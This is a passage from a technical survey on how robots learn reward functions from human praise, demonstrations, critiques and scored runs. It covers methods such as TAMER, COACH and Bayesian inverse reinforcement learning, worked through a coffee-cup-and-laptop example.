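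Those 19 people had been training a short-sighted program and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) tested this by having people train a simulated robot to navigate a 30-square grid, with a different discount factor for each group. People adapted their rewards, and most of those with factors of 0.99 or 1 punished more than they praised. But success still fell sharply as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 learned reward models contained a loop with positive total reward. Such loops appeared in the models learned from half of the people who had mostly punished.

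Knox and Stone then changed the task so that it no longer ended at the goal. A robot that reached the goal went straight back to the start and could keep earning praise, so it no longer lost future rewards by finishing. Discount factors from 0 to 0.99 now gave similar success rates, but the far-sighted robots adapted better when Knox and Stone blocked the usual path just before the goal. With a factor of 0.99, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots found another way round, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower factors.

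A robot that has learned only what to do in each place needs new instructions when the scene changes, as with the moved laptop. Knox, Stone and Breazeal write that the trainer of a short-sighted robot has to "micromanage" it. Far-sighted learning avoids this but has so far been hard to achieve outside small problems. On the 30-square grid, the program could recompute the value of every square about 40 times per step. When it planned only outward from its current position, as programs must in larger tasks, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. Praise had made the squares it had already visited look better to the program than the unexplored ones, so it tended to stay among them. Li and colleagues later eased this problem by starting TAMER from a demonstration.

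### Praise as a comparison with current behaviour

TAMER treats H as a fixed rule, or at most a slowly changing one. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested that assumption by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds, it crossed the forbidden area, took a safe but slow route, or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round, it took the safe, slow route for every group.

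People rated the first step of that third round on a scale from −50 to 50. Those who had been watching the bad dog gave it an average of 9.8, those who had already seen the slow route twice gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the best route gave it −10.8. People were rewarding improvement, so the same action in the same place could earn praise or punishment depending on what the dog had done before.

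MacGlashan and colleagues therefore interpret a reward as an estimate of the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run reward of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the long-run reward of following the current policy from s. In the cup example, suppose that crossing the laptop earns a total reward of −2, skirting its edge −1.5, and taking the full detour −1. While the arm nearly always crosses the laptop, skirting the edge has an advantage of about 0.5 and deserves praise. Once the arm has learned the detour, the same path has an advantage of about −0.5 and deserves punishment. The detour's own advantage shrinks to zero as it becomes routine, which would explain why trainers praise less as a robot improves, although fatigue may also contribute.

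TAMER would try to fit one number to both reactions. It can also go wrong when praise fades. If the owner stops giving feedback on the detour, a version that counts silence as zero will lower its predicted reward for the detour, and the robot may abandon a behaviour that the owner was happy with. MacGlashan and colleagues report an example of such unlearning in their robot tests.

Their alternative, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), doesn't predict rewards at all. It uses each reward f to adjust the parameters θ of the policy directly:

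θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇π is the change in θ that raises this probability fastest. Praise makes the action more likely and punishment makes it less likely. Dividing by π compensates for the fact that the robot takes some actions, and hears about them, more often than others. If people's rewards really equal the advantage on average, the policy converges to one that no small change can improve. The version for live training applies each reward to actions from a fraction of a second earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to teach five behaviours to a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from noisy camera data.

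COACH produces a policy without any reward function, so neither the owner nor the robot can learn from it that laptops matter. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues apply an update of the same form to the weights of a reward function. The robot plans a policy from its current weights, and when a teacher praises an action, it shifts the weights to make the planned policy more likely to choose that action.

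They tested this with simulated teachers on a grid with forbidden rooms. When the teacher judged only the latest action and assumed perfect behaviour afterwards, a far-sighted robot reached the goal with few violations. When the teacher instead judged each action against the robot's current policy, far-sighted robots reached the goal but broke the rules, and short-sighted ones kept the rules but rarely reached it. The robot took every reward as a comment on its latest action, which was correct only for the first teacher. The result therefore shows the risk of a mismatch between how a teacher gives rewards and how the robot interprets them, and is weak evidence about which kind of teacher is better. The dog experiment suggests that real people often teach in the second way.

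### Praise as evidence about the right action

Griffith and colleagues proposed in *Policy Shaping* (2013) that the robot should ignore the size of a reward and treat it as a vote on whether the action was right. Their method, Advise, assumes that the person's votes are correct with some probability C. If an action has received Δ more votes for than against, the probability that it is right is

C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

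When C is 0.8, one vote in favour gives a probability of 0.8, two in favour give 0.94, and one for and one against give 0.5. C serves much the same purpose as the rationality coefficient β.

Advise also lets the robot learn from a separate task reward. It multiplies the action probabilities from the robot's own experience by those from the owner's votes, then rescales the products to add up to one. Suppose the robot's experience gives 0.6 to the straight path and 0.4 to the detour, and the owner has voted once against the straight path and once for the detour, giving 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the detour's probability rises to 0.73. Extra praise makes the robot more confident that an action is right, but it can't create a praise loop, because the robot never adds up the votes as reward. The weakness of Advise, like TAMER, is that it interprets a vote the same way throughout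 training. If the owner praises skirting the laptop early on because it is an improvement, they will have to outvote that praise later.

### Praise as an addition to an existing reward

When a task already has a reward function R, the simplest way to use a person's praise is to add it to R. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out when adding something to a reward is safe. The safe bonuses have the form that Xu and colleagues use, where Φ is a number, called a potential, attached to each state:

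F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, such a bonus never changes which policies are best, while adding a bonus of any other form makes the robot choose a wrong policy in at least one task.

The first part follows from summing the discounted bonuses along a trajectory, which are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. All the terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started, so the bonuses can't favour one policy over another. If the task can end, the potential of the final state must be zero for this to hold.

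Human praise rarely satisfies this condition. An owner who praises the arm for moving towards the destination would have to take back a matching amount of praise each time it moved away. Otherwise the arm can keep earning praise by moving back and forth.

Even uniform praise fails when the task has an end. With a discount factor of 0.99, praise of 0.2 on every step is the same as a potential of −20 everywhere, since 0.99 × (−20) + 20 = 0.2. The potential has to rise to zero when the task ends, so the last step would need a bonus of 20 to make up for the praise the robot loses by finishing, which no owner would think to give. A task that never ends needs no such bonus, which is why returning the robot to the start helped in the grid experiments. If people judge a robot against its own recent behaviour, their praise isn't a fixed function of the states.

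Knox and Stone also tried combining human rewards with a task's own reward. They got the most consistent gains by letting the predicted human reward influence the choice of action. Adding it to the task reward sometimes helped, but the results depended heavily on its weight. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the central theoretical contribution of this line of work as the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

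### How people give rewards

All these methods assume that a reward refers to something the robot has already done. Thomaz and Breazeal found in *Teachable robots* (2008) that this is often untrue. In their study, people teaching a simulated kitchen robot used rewards to guide its next action as well as to judge its last one. If the arm stops beside the laptop and the owner presses "good" to encourage it to go around, TAMER wrongly credits the movement that brought the arm there. Thomaz and Breazeal then gave people a separate way to direct the robot's attention or suggest its next action, which made learning faster and safer.

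They also saw the bias towards praise. In the first quarter of training, when the robot performed worst, 16 of 18 people gave more positive rewards than negative ones. The robot's appearance may add to this bias. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people recordings of a robot trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in place. Half the attempts failed. When the robot's screen displayed a cute face, people gave an average of 2.65 positive judgements for each negative one, compared with 1.71 for a plainer face. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061), and because nobody was training the robot live, the study can't show whether a cute robot would learn worse.

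Eggers and colleagues suggest randomly turning some praise into punishment when a trainer too often praises bad actions. Their program identifies such trainers by comparing their feedback with the task's true reward, which a robot learning only from its owner doesn't have.

People can learn to give rewards that a robot can safely add up, but it doesn't come naturally. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) asked 20 novices to score eight preset movements of a small robot arm with a slider. The learning algorithm added the scores up over time, so the correct score penalized the arm's distance from the target at that moment plus the size of the movement, regardless of its direction. A large movement that landed exactly on the target could therefore deserve the lowest score, −100, even though most people would want to praise it.

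Half the novices practised with the correct score displayed next to their own. Afterwards, the error in the paths that the robot learned from them fell by 89 per cent, while the unguided group did not improve significantly. On a second task without guidance, the trained group's scores were 64 per cent closer to the correct ones. The robot's error fell by 70 per cent, but not significantly (p = 0.27). The training needs a task whose correct reward is already known, so its usefulness depends on whether the skill carries over to tasks where the reward is unknown. The scores on the second task suggest that it does, but the change in the robot's error is inconclusive.

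### Live training since 2025

TAMER's original form is still used where actions are few and slow. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), a child teaches a robot classmate by marking each of its answers +1 or −1, and the robot updates its score for that answer. The robot waits for each mark, so there is no feedback delay to model. The exercise is partly meant to help the child, who has to think about the material to judge the answers.

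Constant judging is tiring, so newer systems try to keep using a person's judgements after the person stops giving rewards. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes one such system, GUIDE, in which a person watches a program act and gives a continuous rating between −1 and 1. The program trains on these ratings together with a reward for finishing the task, and also saves them to train a model of the person's judgements. When the person leaves, the model continues to supply ratings, which reflect the person's habits, including any tendency to praise too much.

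Learning from rewards alone is a problem for physical robots because the reward comes only after the mistake. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) places learning from evaluations close to ordinary reinforcement learning, because the robot still has to explore for itself. An arm that learns to avoid a laptop this way has to pass over it first. In *Toward Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Partial States for Social HRI*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues avoid this by letting the supervisor cancel an action before the robot carries it out.

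Other recent systems reduce exploration by starting from demonstrations, and they need much less feedback from the person than TAMER did. *USER* (2026) trained a real robot to tighten a cap using 20 demonstrations and occasional rewards from a person. For inserting a peg, it replaced the person with an image classifier that gives a yes/no judgement, and the robot learned about as well as it did from human rewards. Sparse rewards save the person a lot of work, but the robot must again work out which of its many movements led to the result, a problem that TAMER had largely avoided.

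*OHP-RL* (2026) uses interventions instead of ratings. A person takes over a robot arm when it is going wrong, and the system treats this as a sign that the person prefers the corrected action to the robot's own. It also learns in which states to rely on those preferences and in which to rely on the task's success reward. On three real manipulation tasks, this reduced the intervention needed and worked better than imitating the person's corrections when those were imprecise. Learning still became harder as the tasks grew longer.

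## Starting from demonstrations and correcting with supervisor rewards

A robot that starts from a demonstration already has a rough idea of the task, so the supervisor can concentrate on what the demonstration left out or got wrong. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The person gives one or a few demonstrations, and the robot infers a first reward function from them by IRL.
2. The robot plans a policy for that reward function and acts on it.
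3. The supervisor watches and judges what the robot does.
4. The robot updates the reward function to fit the judgements and returns to step 2.

In the cup example, demonstrations with the laptop at the edge of the table teach the arm to be quick. When somebody puts the laptop in the way, the arm moves straight over it and the owner objects. The arm learns the reward weight for the laptop from that objection, because the demonstrations hadn't taught it.

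### One demonstration, then TAMER

Li and colleagues run Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm on a single demonstration and use the result as TAMER's starting estimate of the trainer's rewards, Ĥ. The trainer's key presses then change Ĥ as in standard TAMER.

Li and colleagues wanted to help robots that plan only outward from their current position, which tend to stay among squares where the trainer has already praised them. If such a robot never gets near the goal, the trainer has no chance to reward it there. One remedy is to start with high predicted rewards everywhere, so that every untried action looks attractive. Li and colleagues point out that the robot would then try nearly everything and might not respond to its trainer for a long time. A demonstration instead makes only one route attractive. Because their features amounted to roughly one per square, the projection algorithm tends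 to give positive weights to the squares on the demonstrated path.

Li and colleagues tested this on a grid of 30 squares. A wall separates the starting square from the goal next to it, so the shortest path takes 19 steps. The trainer steered the robot to the goal once with the keyboard, then trained it with rewards until it had learned an optimal policy. The researchers ran 10 trials with the demonstration and 10 without it at each of four discount factors.

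With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, robots that started from a demonstration needed three or four episodes, instead of five to eight without one. With factors of 0 and 0.7, the demonstration saved only about one episode. This makes sense because IRL produces a reward meant to be added up over a whole run, and a robot that looks only one step ahead can't use much of it.

The first episode took about as many steps with the demonstration as without it. Li and colleagues suggest that the planner had not yet calculated the values of enough squares for the new reward to matter. This is disappointing for a physical robot, because people would most like to make the first attempt safer.

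One of the paper's authors did all the training, so the result does not show what ordinary users would achieve. The same author gave the demonstrations and so knew which robots had received one. Most TAMER trainers praise more than they punish, but with a discount factor of 0, 82 per cent of this author's feedback was negative without a demonstration and 70 per cent with one.

### When corrections erase the demonstration

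Copying an IRL reward into TAMER requires choosing how much the demonstration counts relative to a supervisor's key press, because IRL does not determine the scale of the reward weights, while each key press has a fixed value.

Suppose the demonstrations gave a weight of 0.3 to moving towards the destination and 0 to being above the laptop. The arm moves forward over the laptop and the owner presses "bad", so h = −1. Ignoring the delay, TAMER had predicted 0.3, so its error is −1.3. With a learning rate of 0.2, both weights fall by 0.26, to 0.04 and −0.26. After this one key press, moving forward over the laptop scores −0.22, so the arm moves sideways instead, which scores 0.

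If the owner presses "bad" again before the arm has left the laptop, the weights fall to −0.12 and −0.42. The arm now avoids moving towards the destination even over bare table. The owner objected only to the laptop, but the update also lowered the weight for moving towards the destination, because that feature was active at the time. This erased what the arm had learned from the demonstration. Starting with a weight of 3 instead of 0.3 would better preserve what it learned, but the owner would then need three key presses to turn the arm aside.

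A robot can avoid this by keeping the demonstrations and fitting one reward function to them and the judgements together.

### Approved runs as new demonstrations

The easiest way to combine demonstrations with supervisor rewards is to treat behaviour the supervisor approves of as another demonstration. *Combination of learning from non-optimal demonstrations and feedbacks using inverse reinforcement learning* (Ezzeddine, Mourad and colleagues, 2018) applies maximum-entropy IRL to imperfect demonstrations, then uses feedback to improve the policy. A follow-up, *Learning from Demonstrations and Human Evaluative Feedbacks* (Araabi, Nili Ahmadabadi and colleagues, 2020), uses the feedback in IRL itself. The teacher gives a few demonstrations, then makes yes/no judgements as the robot acts. The robot uses this judged experience as further demonstrations and re-estimates the reward by solving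 one optimization problem, which allows for mistakes in the feedback.

The earlier three-path example shows how supervisor rewards can correct an estimate from demonstrations. The owner's demonstrations averaged one second above the laptop, so the inferred penalty was only 0.23 per second. The arm then happens to take the path that avoids the laptop completely, and the owner approves. If the robot has one such approved run for every demonstration, the average falls to half a second and the inferred penalty rises to 0.75 per second. By approving these runs, the owner reveals part of the preference that unsteady steering had hidden, without having to steer any better.

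Araabi and colleagues tested their method in a simulated navigation task, in a driving simulator with human teachers, and on a mobile robot. The method improved learning where standard IRL failed, and with less loss during learning than when learning from feedback alone.

This approach suits a teacher who has few good demonstrations and wants to answer only yes or no. But approval can mean "better than before", as it did for the people who trained the virtual dog. An owner might approve a run in which the robot spent one second above the laptop because it spent three seconds there in the previous run. If the robot stores the approved run as a demonstration, the run will keep biasing the reward estimate toward that behavior long after the owner expects better. The robot could reduce this problem by giving old approvals less weight.

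### Learning from failed runs

When the supervisor rejects a run, the rejection indicates only that something in the run was wrong. For example, an arm that fails by carrying a cup over a laptop may still have kept the cup level and delivered it on time.

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, handle this by giving each feature two weights and adding them. The first, w_D, pulls the robot towards the successful runs, as in maximum-entropy IRL. The second pushes it away from the failures:

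w_F = (μ − μ_F) ÷ λ

Here μ is the robot's current feature total, μ_F is the average total in the failed runs, and λ controls how strongly failures count. Suppose the failed runs and the robot's current runs all reach the destination, but the failed runs spend three seconds above the laptop and the current runs spend one. With λ = 4, the laptop's w_F is (1 − 3) ÷ 4 = −0.5. The totals for reaching the destination are equal, so its w_F is zero and the failures don't discourage the robot from delivering the cup. The algorithm starts with a large λ, which makes the failures almost irrelevant, and lowers it gradually because abrupt changes in w_F can make learning oscillate.

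The first tests used a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. In one scenario, the successful runs showed only how to reach the target and the failed runs showed only collisions. In another, the failed runs collided but also reached the target. In both, the method earned more of the true reward than maximum causal entropy IRL trained on the successful runs alone. It also did better in a third scenario, where the successful runs already showed everything the robot needed. This advantage held even when successful runs came from 2,000 starting positions and failed runs from only five.

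The evidence from real robots is weaker. Shiarlis and colleagues recorded 47 runs in which an expert steered a telepresence robot towards a person while politely avoiding another. For safety, they produced 59 failed runs in a simulator by deliberately running into people, following them or standing too close. They had no true reward to score against, so they fitted one reward function to the good runs and another to the bad ones, treated both as the truth, and used them to generate the test data. By that measure, adding failures helped the learned policy match the good runs. It did little to reduce bad behaviour, because imitating the good runs had already prevented it. They had not yet run a learned policy on the robot.

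Lee, Choi and Oh (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, object that failed runs are poor evidence of what not to do, precisely because they may contain good behaviour. They instead label each demonstrator with a proficiency l between −1 and +1. A demonstrator at +1 pursues the true reward and one at −1 pursues its exact opposite. The algorithm multiplies the usual similarity between two demonstrators' rewards by

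cos(π/2 × |l₁ − l₂|)

This value is 1 for two experts, 0 for an expert and someone of proficiency 0, and −1 for an expert and someone of proficiency −1. The person of proficiency 0 therefore provides no information about the expert's reward. In simulation, the method recovered the reward more accurately from a mixture of positive and negative demonstrations than from the same number of positive ones.

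This model may fit people who fail on purpose, but it doesn't fit clumsy people, because an owner who accidentally drags the cup over the laptop is not trying to drench it. Someone also has to supply each demonstrator's proficiency. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2025) removes that requirement by estimating each demonstrator's skill along with the reward. It models both a bias in what the demonstrator pursues and the variability of their actions.

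### Marking good and bad stretches

A supervisor can also say which part of a run was wrong. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018), the robot shows a run, and the supervisor marks the points where it changes from good to bad or back. If the arm does well except while crossing the laptop, two marks are enough to label every step.

Cui and Niekum add a person's "good" and "bad" labels for actions to Bayesian IRL. They assume the probability that the person calls an action good equals the probability Bayesian IRL assigns to choosing that action, and the probability of "bad" is one minus that.

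A "bad" label usually carries less information than a "good" one. If the arm can move in eight directions and only one is right, "good" identifies it, while "bad" leaves seven possibilities. The model also underestimates how likely a person is to approve of an action when several are equally good. Because the probabilities of choosing each action add up to one, the model gives two perfect actions at most a one-half probability each of being labelled "good", although a sensible person would approve of both.

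The researchers compared their method with one in which the supervisor gives the correct action in the states where the robot is most uncertain. On 8-by-8 grids with random rewards, the robot received either a critique of an eight-step run or eight correct actions in each round. As expected, it learned more from the correct actions at first. After 12 rounds the two methods were close, with critiques ahead on the grids with fewer features. Each run needed only about two marks, so the robot learned clearly more from critiques per unit of supervisor effort. In a simulated task of placing an object beside two others, critiques were better after five rounds even without counting effort.

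The comparison of effort assumes that placing a mark takes as much work as giving one correct action. A program that knew the true reward, rather than a person, did all the labelling in the experiments. A person would have to watch the run closely, and perhaps replay it, to place a mark accurately. In a test with 40 per cent of the labels wrong, lowering α, which makes the robot trust each label less, improved the result. This kind of feedback suits recorded runs that a person can review at their own pace, and Cui and Niekum suggest that a robot in trouble could send a recording to a remote call centre.

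### Scoring whole runs

When a supervisor scores a complete run, IRL becomes ordinary regression. The robot already has the run's feature totals, and the score is the run's total reward, so the robot only has to find the weights that fit best.

In the earlier example, the owner's reward falls by 0.1 for each second of travel and by a further 0.75 for each second above the laptop. The ten-second detour avoids the laptop and scores −1, so the weight on time must be −0.1. The five-second path spends two seconds above the laptop and scores −2, so the weight on the laptop must be (−2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = −0.75. These two scores determine both weights exactly, including their size, which can't be learned from choices between paths. They also rule out a reward of zero everywhere.

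Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, emphasize that the supervisor doesn't have to perform the task and the runs don't have to be good. They also prove that if no score is off by more than δ and the fitted weights reproduce every score to within ε, the robot's policy earns at most 2(δ + ε) less than the best one. This bound holds when the feature totals of both policies are weighted averages of those in the scored runs. If all the scored runs cross the laptop, the detour's totals aren't such an average, and the bound doesn't apply. Designing a run with the missing feature totals is difficult because finding a policy that produces chosen totals is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases.

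Their experiment divided a satellite image into 1,350 patches and gave road a reward of 10, grass 1, dirt 0, shrubs −5 and trees −10. A simulated robot wandered at random and a program scored its runs. After nine runs, with scores off by up to 100 per cent, the robot's policy achieved almost 0.8 of the best possible value. With exact scores for 30 runs and about 63,000 features, it exceeded 0.88 because the learning method favoured solutions in which most weights are zero. The learned reward also worked on a part of the image that was not used for any of the runs.

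These figures slightly overstate performance because Burchfiel and colleagues shift all the rewards so that the lowest is zero, which raises dirt to 10 and road to 20. A robot that stayed on bare dirt the whole time would score at least 0.5.

The random errors in the experiment were also as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so they partly cancelled out, but consistent human generosity would not. If the cup's owner adds 1 to every score out of kindness, the detour scores 0 and the straight path −1. The same calculation now gives weights of 0 for time and −0.5 for the laptop, so the learned reward no longer penalizes the arm for taking longer. Adding a constant to the regression would fix this, but would require at least one more scored run.

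El Asri and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an expert can score existing records. They applied this to a spoken dialogue system, where logs of past conversations are plentiful. On synthetic data, learning from scores outperformed standard IRL only when the quality of the runs met certain conditions. Scoring suits tasks that have a large archive or that people naturally judge as a whole. It works poorly when an owner can see that the arm went wrong but cannot tell whether the run deserves −2 or −3.

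### Adversarial imitation with human rewards

Most of the methods so far need a designer to choose features. Adversarial imitation avoids this by training two neural networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell the demonstrated actions from the robot's, and the robot's policy learns to produce actions that the discriminator mistakes for demonstrated ones. If the robot succeeds completely, its behavior is indistinguishable from the demonstrator's, so it also reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes.

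Huang, Juan and colleagues (2021), in *GAN-Based Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration and Human Evaluative Feedback*, add a third network, H, that predicts a trainer's rewards. The robot learns from the sum

reward = discriminator's score + α × H(s, a)

The discriminator gives high scores to actions that resemble the demonstrations. The trainer gives +1 for a good action and −1 for a bad one, with a larger reward when the robot reaches the goal and a larger punishment when it fails. To save the trainer work, the system labels every demonstrated step +1 automatically. At first α is small, and the robot mostly imitates. Once the discriminator is accurate, the researchers stop training it and raise α, so that the human rewards can steer the robot away from the demonstrator's mistakes.

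They tested this on six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged half-cheetah run. Each robot received 10 deliberately imperfect demonstrations, and pole balancing was also tested with optimal ones. Robots trained by imitation alone did about as well as the demonstrations or worse. With human rewards added, they reached optimal or nearly optimal performance in every task.

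The half-cheetah result is the most interesting. Robots that learned from only the fixed discriminator or only the human rewards ended up far worse than the demonstrations, while robots that learned from both did better than the demonstrations. Huang and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations give a general outline of the behaviour and the rewards fill in details.

Several things made the test easier than real use. The demonstrations came from trained programs, not people, and the paper's first authors gave all the feedback. They also chose α separately for each task to get the best performance. Raising α beyond 0.5 made both the half-cheetah and a hopping robot perform worse, and a user who had no true reward to measure against would struggle to find the right value. Adding up praise over time can also trap a robot in a praise loop. In four of the six tasks, the aim is to keep going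 for as long or as far as possible, so a robot that prolongs the task to collect praise is doing what people want, but the arm with the cup is supposed to stop.

The experiments also don't settle whether demonstrations or rewards are more useful by themselves. Human rewards alone did better than the discriminator alone in Mountain Car but much worse in the hopping task. In *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations*, Verma and Acar (2022) tested feedback and demonstrations separately with a pair of programs that had to shoot down spaceships together, and found that feedback helped more. But the programs also received the game's own score, and they used the demonstrations directly as stored experience, without inferring a reward from them.

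### Demonstrations as hints for a known reward

If the reward is already known, it defines the task, and the demonstrations only speed up learning. For example, a robot in a maze might earn 10 points for reaching the exit and lose one point per step. This reward is clear, but the robot may wander for thousands of steps before it finds the exit.

*Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2016) uses IRL to infer a reward from demonstrations, then uses that reward as the potential Φ in potential-based shaping. The robot gets a bonus for moving to states that look promising based on the demonstrations. A bad demonstration can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best.

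In a maze, a robot started with 10 human demonstrations that were safe but roundabout. Over 150 attempts, it lost about 94,000 points in total, compared with 152,000 for a robot without demonstrations. It overtook the human's average after 90 attempts instead of 110. However, it did much worse on the first attempt, scoring −7,973 points against −3,730 for the robot without demonstrations.

In a version of the game Super Mario, robots using the fixed potential overtook the human demonstrator after 10,000 games, and robots using ordinary learning did so after 11,000. Robots that kept adjusting the potential during learning needed only about 4,000. Suay and colleagues think the IRL reward did not suit every situation in such a complex game, and that the adjustments helped it generalize. In both tasks, robots without demonstrations reached about the same final performance as those with them,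 as the theory predicts.

This method works well when a sensor or a program can recognize success, for example by checking that the cup has arrived. It can't teach the arm about the laptop unless the known reward already includes it, because the demonstrations don't change the reward.

### Can the robot do better than its teacher?

A robot that learns only by matching the demonstrator's feature totals will do about as well as the demonstrator. It can do better if it plans to maximize the inferred reward instead and the demonstrator's mistakes are irregular, because a good reward function scores those mistakes lower than correct behavior.

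*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) strengthens this effect without more input from the person. The robot first copies the demonstrations, then adds more and more random noise to the copied policy. It assumes that noisier runs are worse and learns a reward function that ranks them that way. If the cup spends longer above the laptop as the noise increases, the learned reward will penalize carrying the cup there. But if every demonstration crosses the laptop, noise may push the arm away from it, and the learned reward will then favor crossing the laptop.

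A supervisor can correct that mistake, because people can often recognize a better run than they can demonstrate. But supervisors can correct only what they can see and judge. If the owner never notices that the cup passes above the keyboard, the arm will not learn to avoid the keyboard from either demonstrations or rewards.

| | Apprenticeship IRL | Interactive shaping | Demonstrations, then supervisor rewards |
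|---|---|---|---|
| What the person gives | Demonstrations of the task | Rewards and punishments while the robot acts | One or a few demonstrations, then judgements of actions, stretches or whole runs |
| What the robot learns | A reward function, and a policy planned from it | A prediction of the person's rewards (TAMER) or a policy (COACH) | Usually a reward function that fits both the demonstrations and the judgements |
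| Whether the future counts | Yes | Usually not in TAMER, because the person has already considered the consequences | Usually yes; in demonstration-seeded TAMER, the benefit was larger when it did |
| When errors occur | Mostly after training, in situations that the demonstrations did not cover | From the first attempt, while the person is watching | During correction, and on the first attempt too; later errors come where both sources left gaps |
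| Whether the robot can exceed its teacher | Sometimes, if it plans for the inferred reward and the teacher's mistakes are irregular | Yes, if the person judges better than they perform | Yes, including when all the demonstrations share a mistake, provided the supervisor notices it |

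## Merging the evidence and choosing what to ask next

A key press can wipe out what a robot learned from a demonstration when both adjust the same weights and nothing fixes how much each should count. Bayesian inference puts them on a common scale. For each candidate reward function R, the robot works out how probable the person's behaviour would be if R were right, and multiplies the results:

P(R | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ P(R) × P(c₁ | R) × P(c₂ | R) × ⋯ × P(cₙ | R)

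P(R) is the prior, and each c is one thing the person did, such as giving a demonstration, rejecting a run or answering a comparison. The result is the robot's belief, a probability for every candidate.

### Every input as a choice

To use this formula, the robot needs a probability for every kind of input. Jeon and colleagues get them all from the Boltzmann model by treating whatever the person does as a choice that roughly maximizes reward, which they call a reward-rational choice. A designer has to specify the options the person was choosing from and the robot behaviour each option stands for. The behaviour is needed because a reward function can score a run of the arm but not a button press or a sentence.

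Leaving the stop button alone stands for the run that the arm was about to complete, and pressing it stands for the run so far followed by standing still. An owner who presses it as the cup nears the laptop would apparently rather have no coffee than let the arm finish that run.

| Input | Options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every run the person could have produced | The run itself |
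| Comparison | The runs that the robot shows | The run itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's run, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Approval or rejection | "Good" or "bad" | For "good", the robot's run; for "bad", the run the person had expected |
| Stop button | Press it or leave it | The run so far, then standing still; or the complete run |
| Instruction | Every instruction the robot understands | Any run that fits the instruction |
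| State of the room | Every state the room could be in | Any past behaviour that would have left the room that way |

The last row covers evidence that people leave unintentionally. If a carpet is spotless even though crossing it is a faster way to the door, people have probably been walking around it, and the robot should too. Metz and colleagues fit descriptions into the same scheme. A person assigns a value to a kind of state and action, and the robot applies that value to every matching step.

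In most rows, the options are a guess. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot never observes the full set and may get it wrong. If the robot assumes that the owner could have steered it along a smooth path, when the joystick allowed only jerky ones, it will conclude that the owner prefers jerky motion.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the inputs are independent once the reward function is fixed. Two rejections count as two pieces of evidence even if both came from the same misunderstanding. An owner who hits the stop button has also chosen not to push the robot gently, which suggests that the problem was serious. Multiplying the probabilities leaves out this information, so Jeon and colleagues propose treating the choice of feedback type as another reward-rational choice.

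### Two rejections in the cup example

The candidates are again "be quick" and "be quick and avoid the laptop", each with a prior probability of one half. A demonstration with the laptop at the edge of the table is equally probable under both, so the belief stays at 50/50. The robot then shows the owner a simulation of the straight path over the laptop, and the owner rejects it.

Suppose that the owner had expected the ten-second detour, so the rejection counts as choosing it, and that β = 2. "Be quick" gives the detour −1 and the straight path −0.5, so the probability of a rejection is

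exp(−2) ÷ (exp(−2) + exp(−1)) = 0.27

"Be quick and avoid the laptop" gives the detour −1 and the straight path −2, so the probability is

exp(−2) ÷ (exp(−2) + exp(−4)) = 0.88

The new probability of "be quick and avoid the laptop" is therefore

0.5 × 0.88 ÷ (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.77

A second rejection raises it to 0.91.

A robot that plans for the average reward would have taken the ten-second detour even at 50/50, but the rejections raise the limit on how long a detour it will accept. At 50/50, the straight path scores −1.25 on average, so the robot will accept a detour of up to 12.5 seconds. After two rejections, the average score falls to −1.87 and the limit rises to 18.7 seconds. If the robot were certain about the laptop, the limit would be 20 seconds.

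### When the robot trusts people too much

Suppose the owner's second key press is a mistake, so the straight path gets one rejection and one approval. With β = 2, the probability of "be quick and avoid the laptop" falls to 0.35, which is still just high enough for the arm to take the ten-second detour.

If the designer had set β at 5, treating the owner as more reliable than they are, the same two key presses would give 0.09 and the arm would cross the keyboard. A high β makes mistakes very improbable, especially serious ones, and approving the straight path is a worse mistake for an owner who cares about the laptop than rejecting it is for an owner in a hurry. The robot therefore interprets the mistaken approval as intentional and the rejection as an accident.

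Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, proved that after a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Understating β mostly slows learning. At β = 0.5, the robot would need seven rejections to become as confident as it would after two at β = 2.

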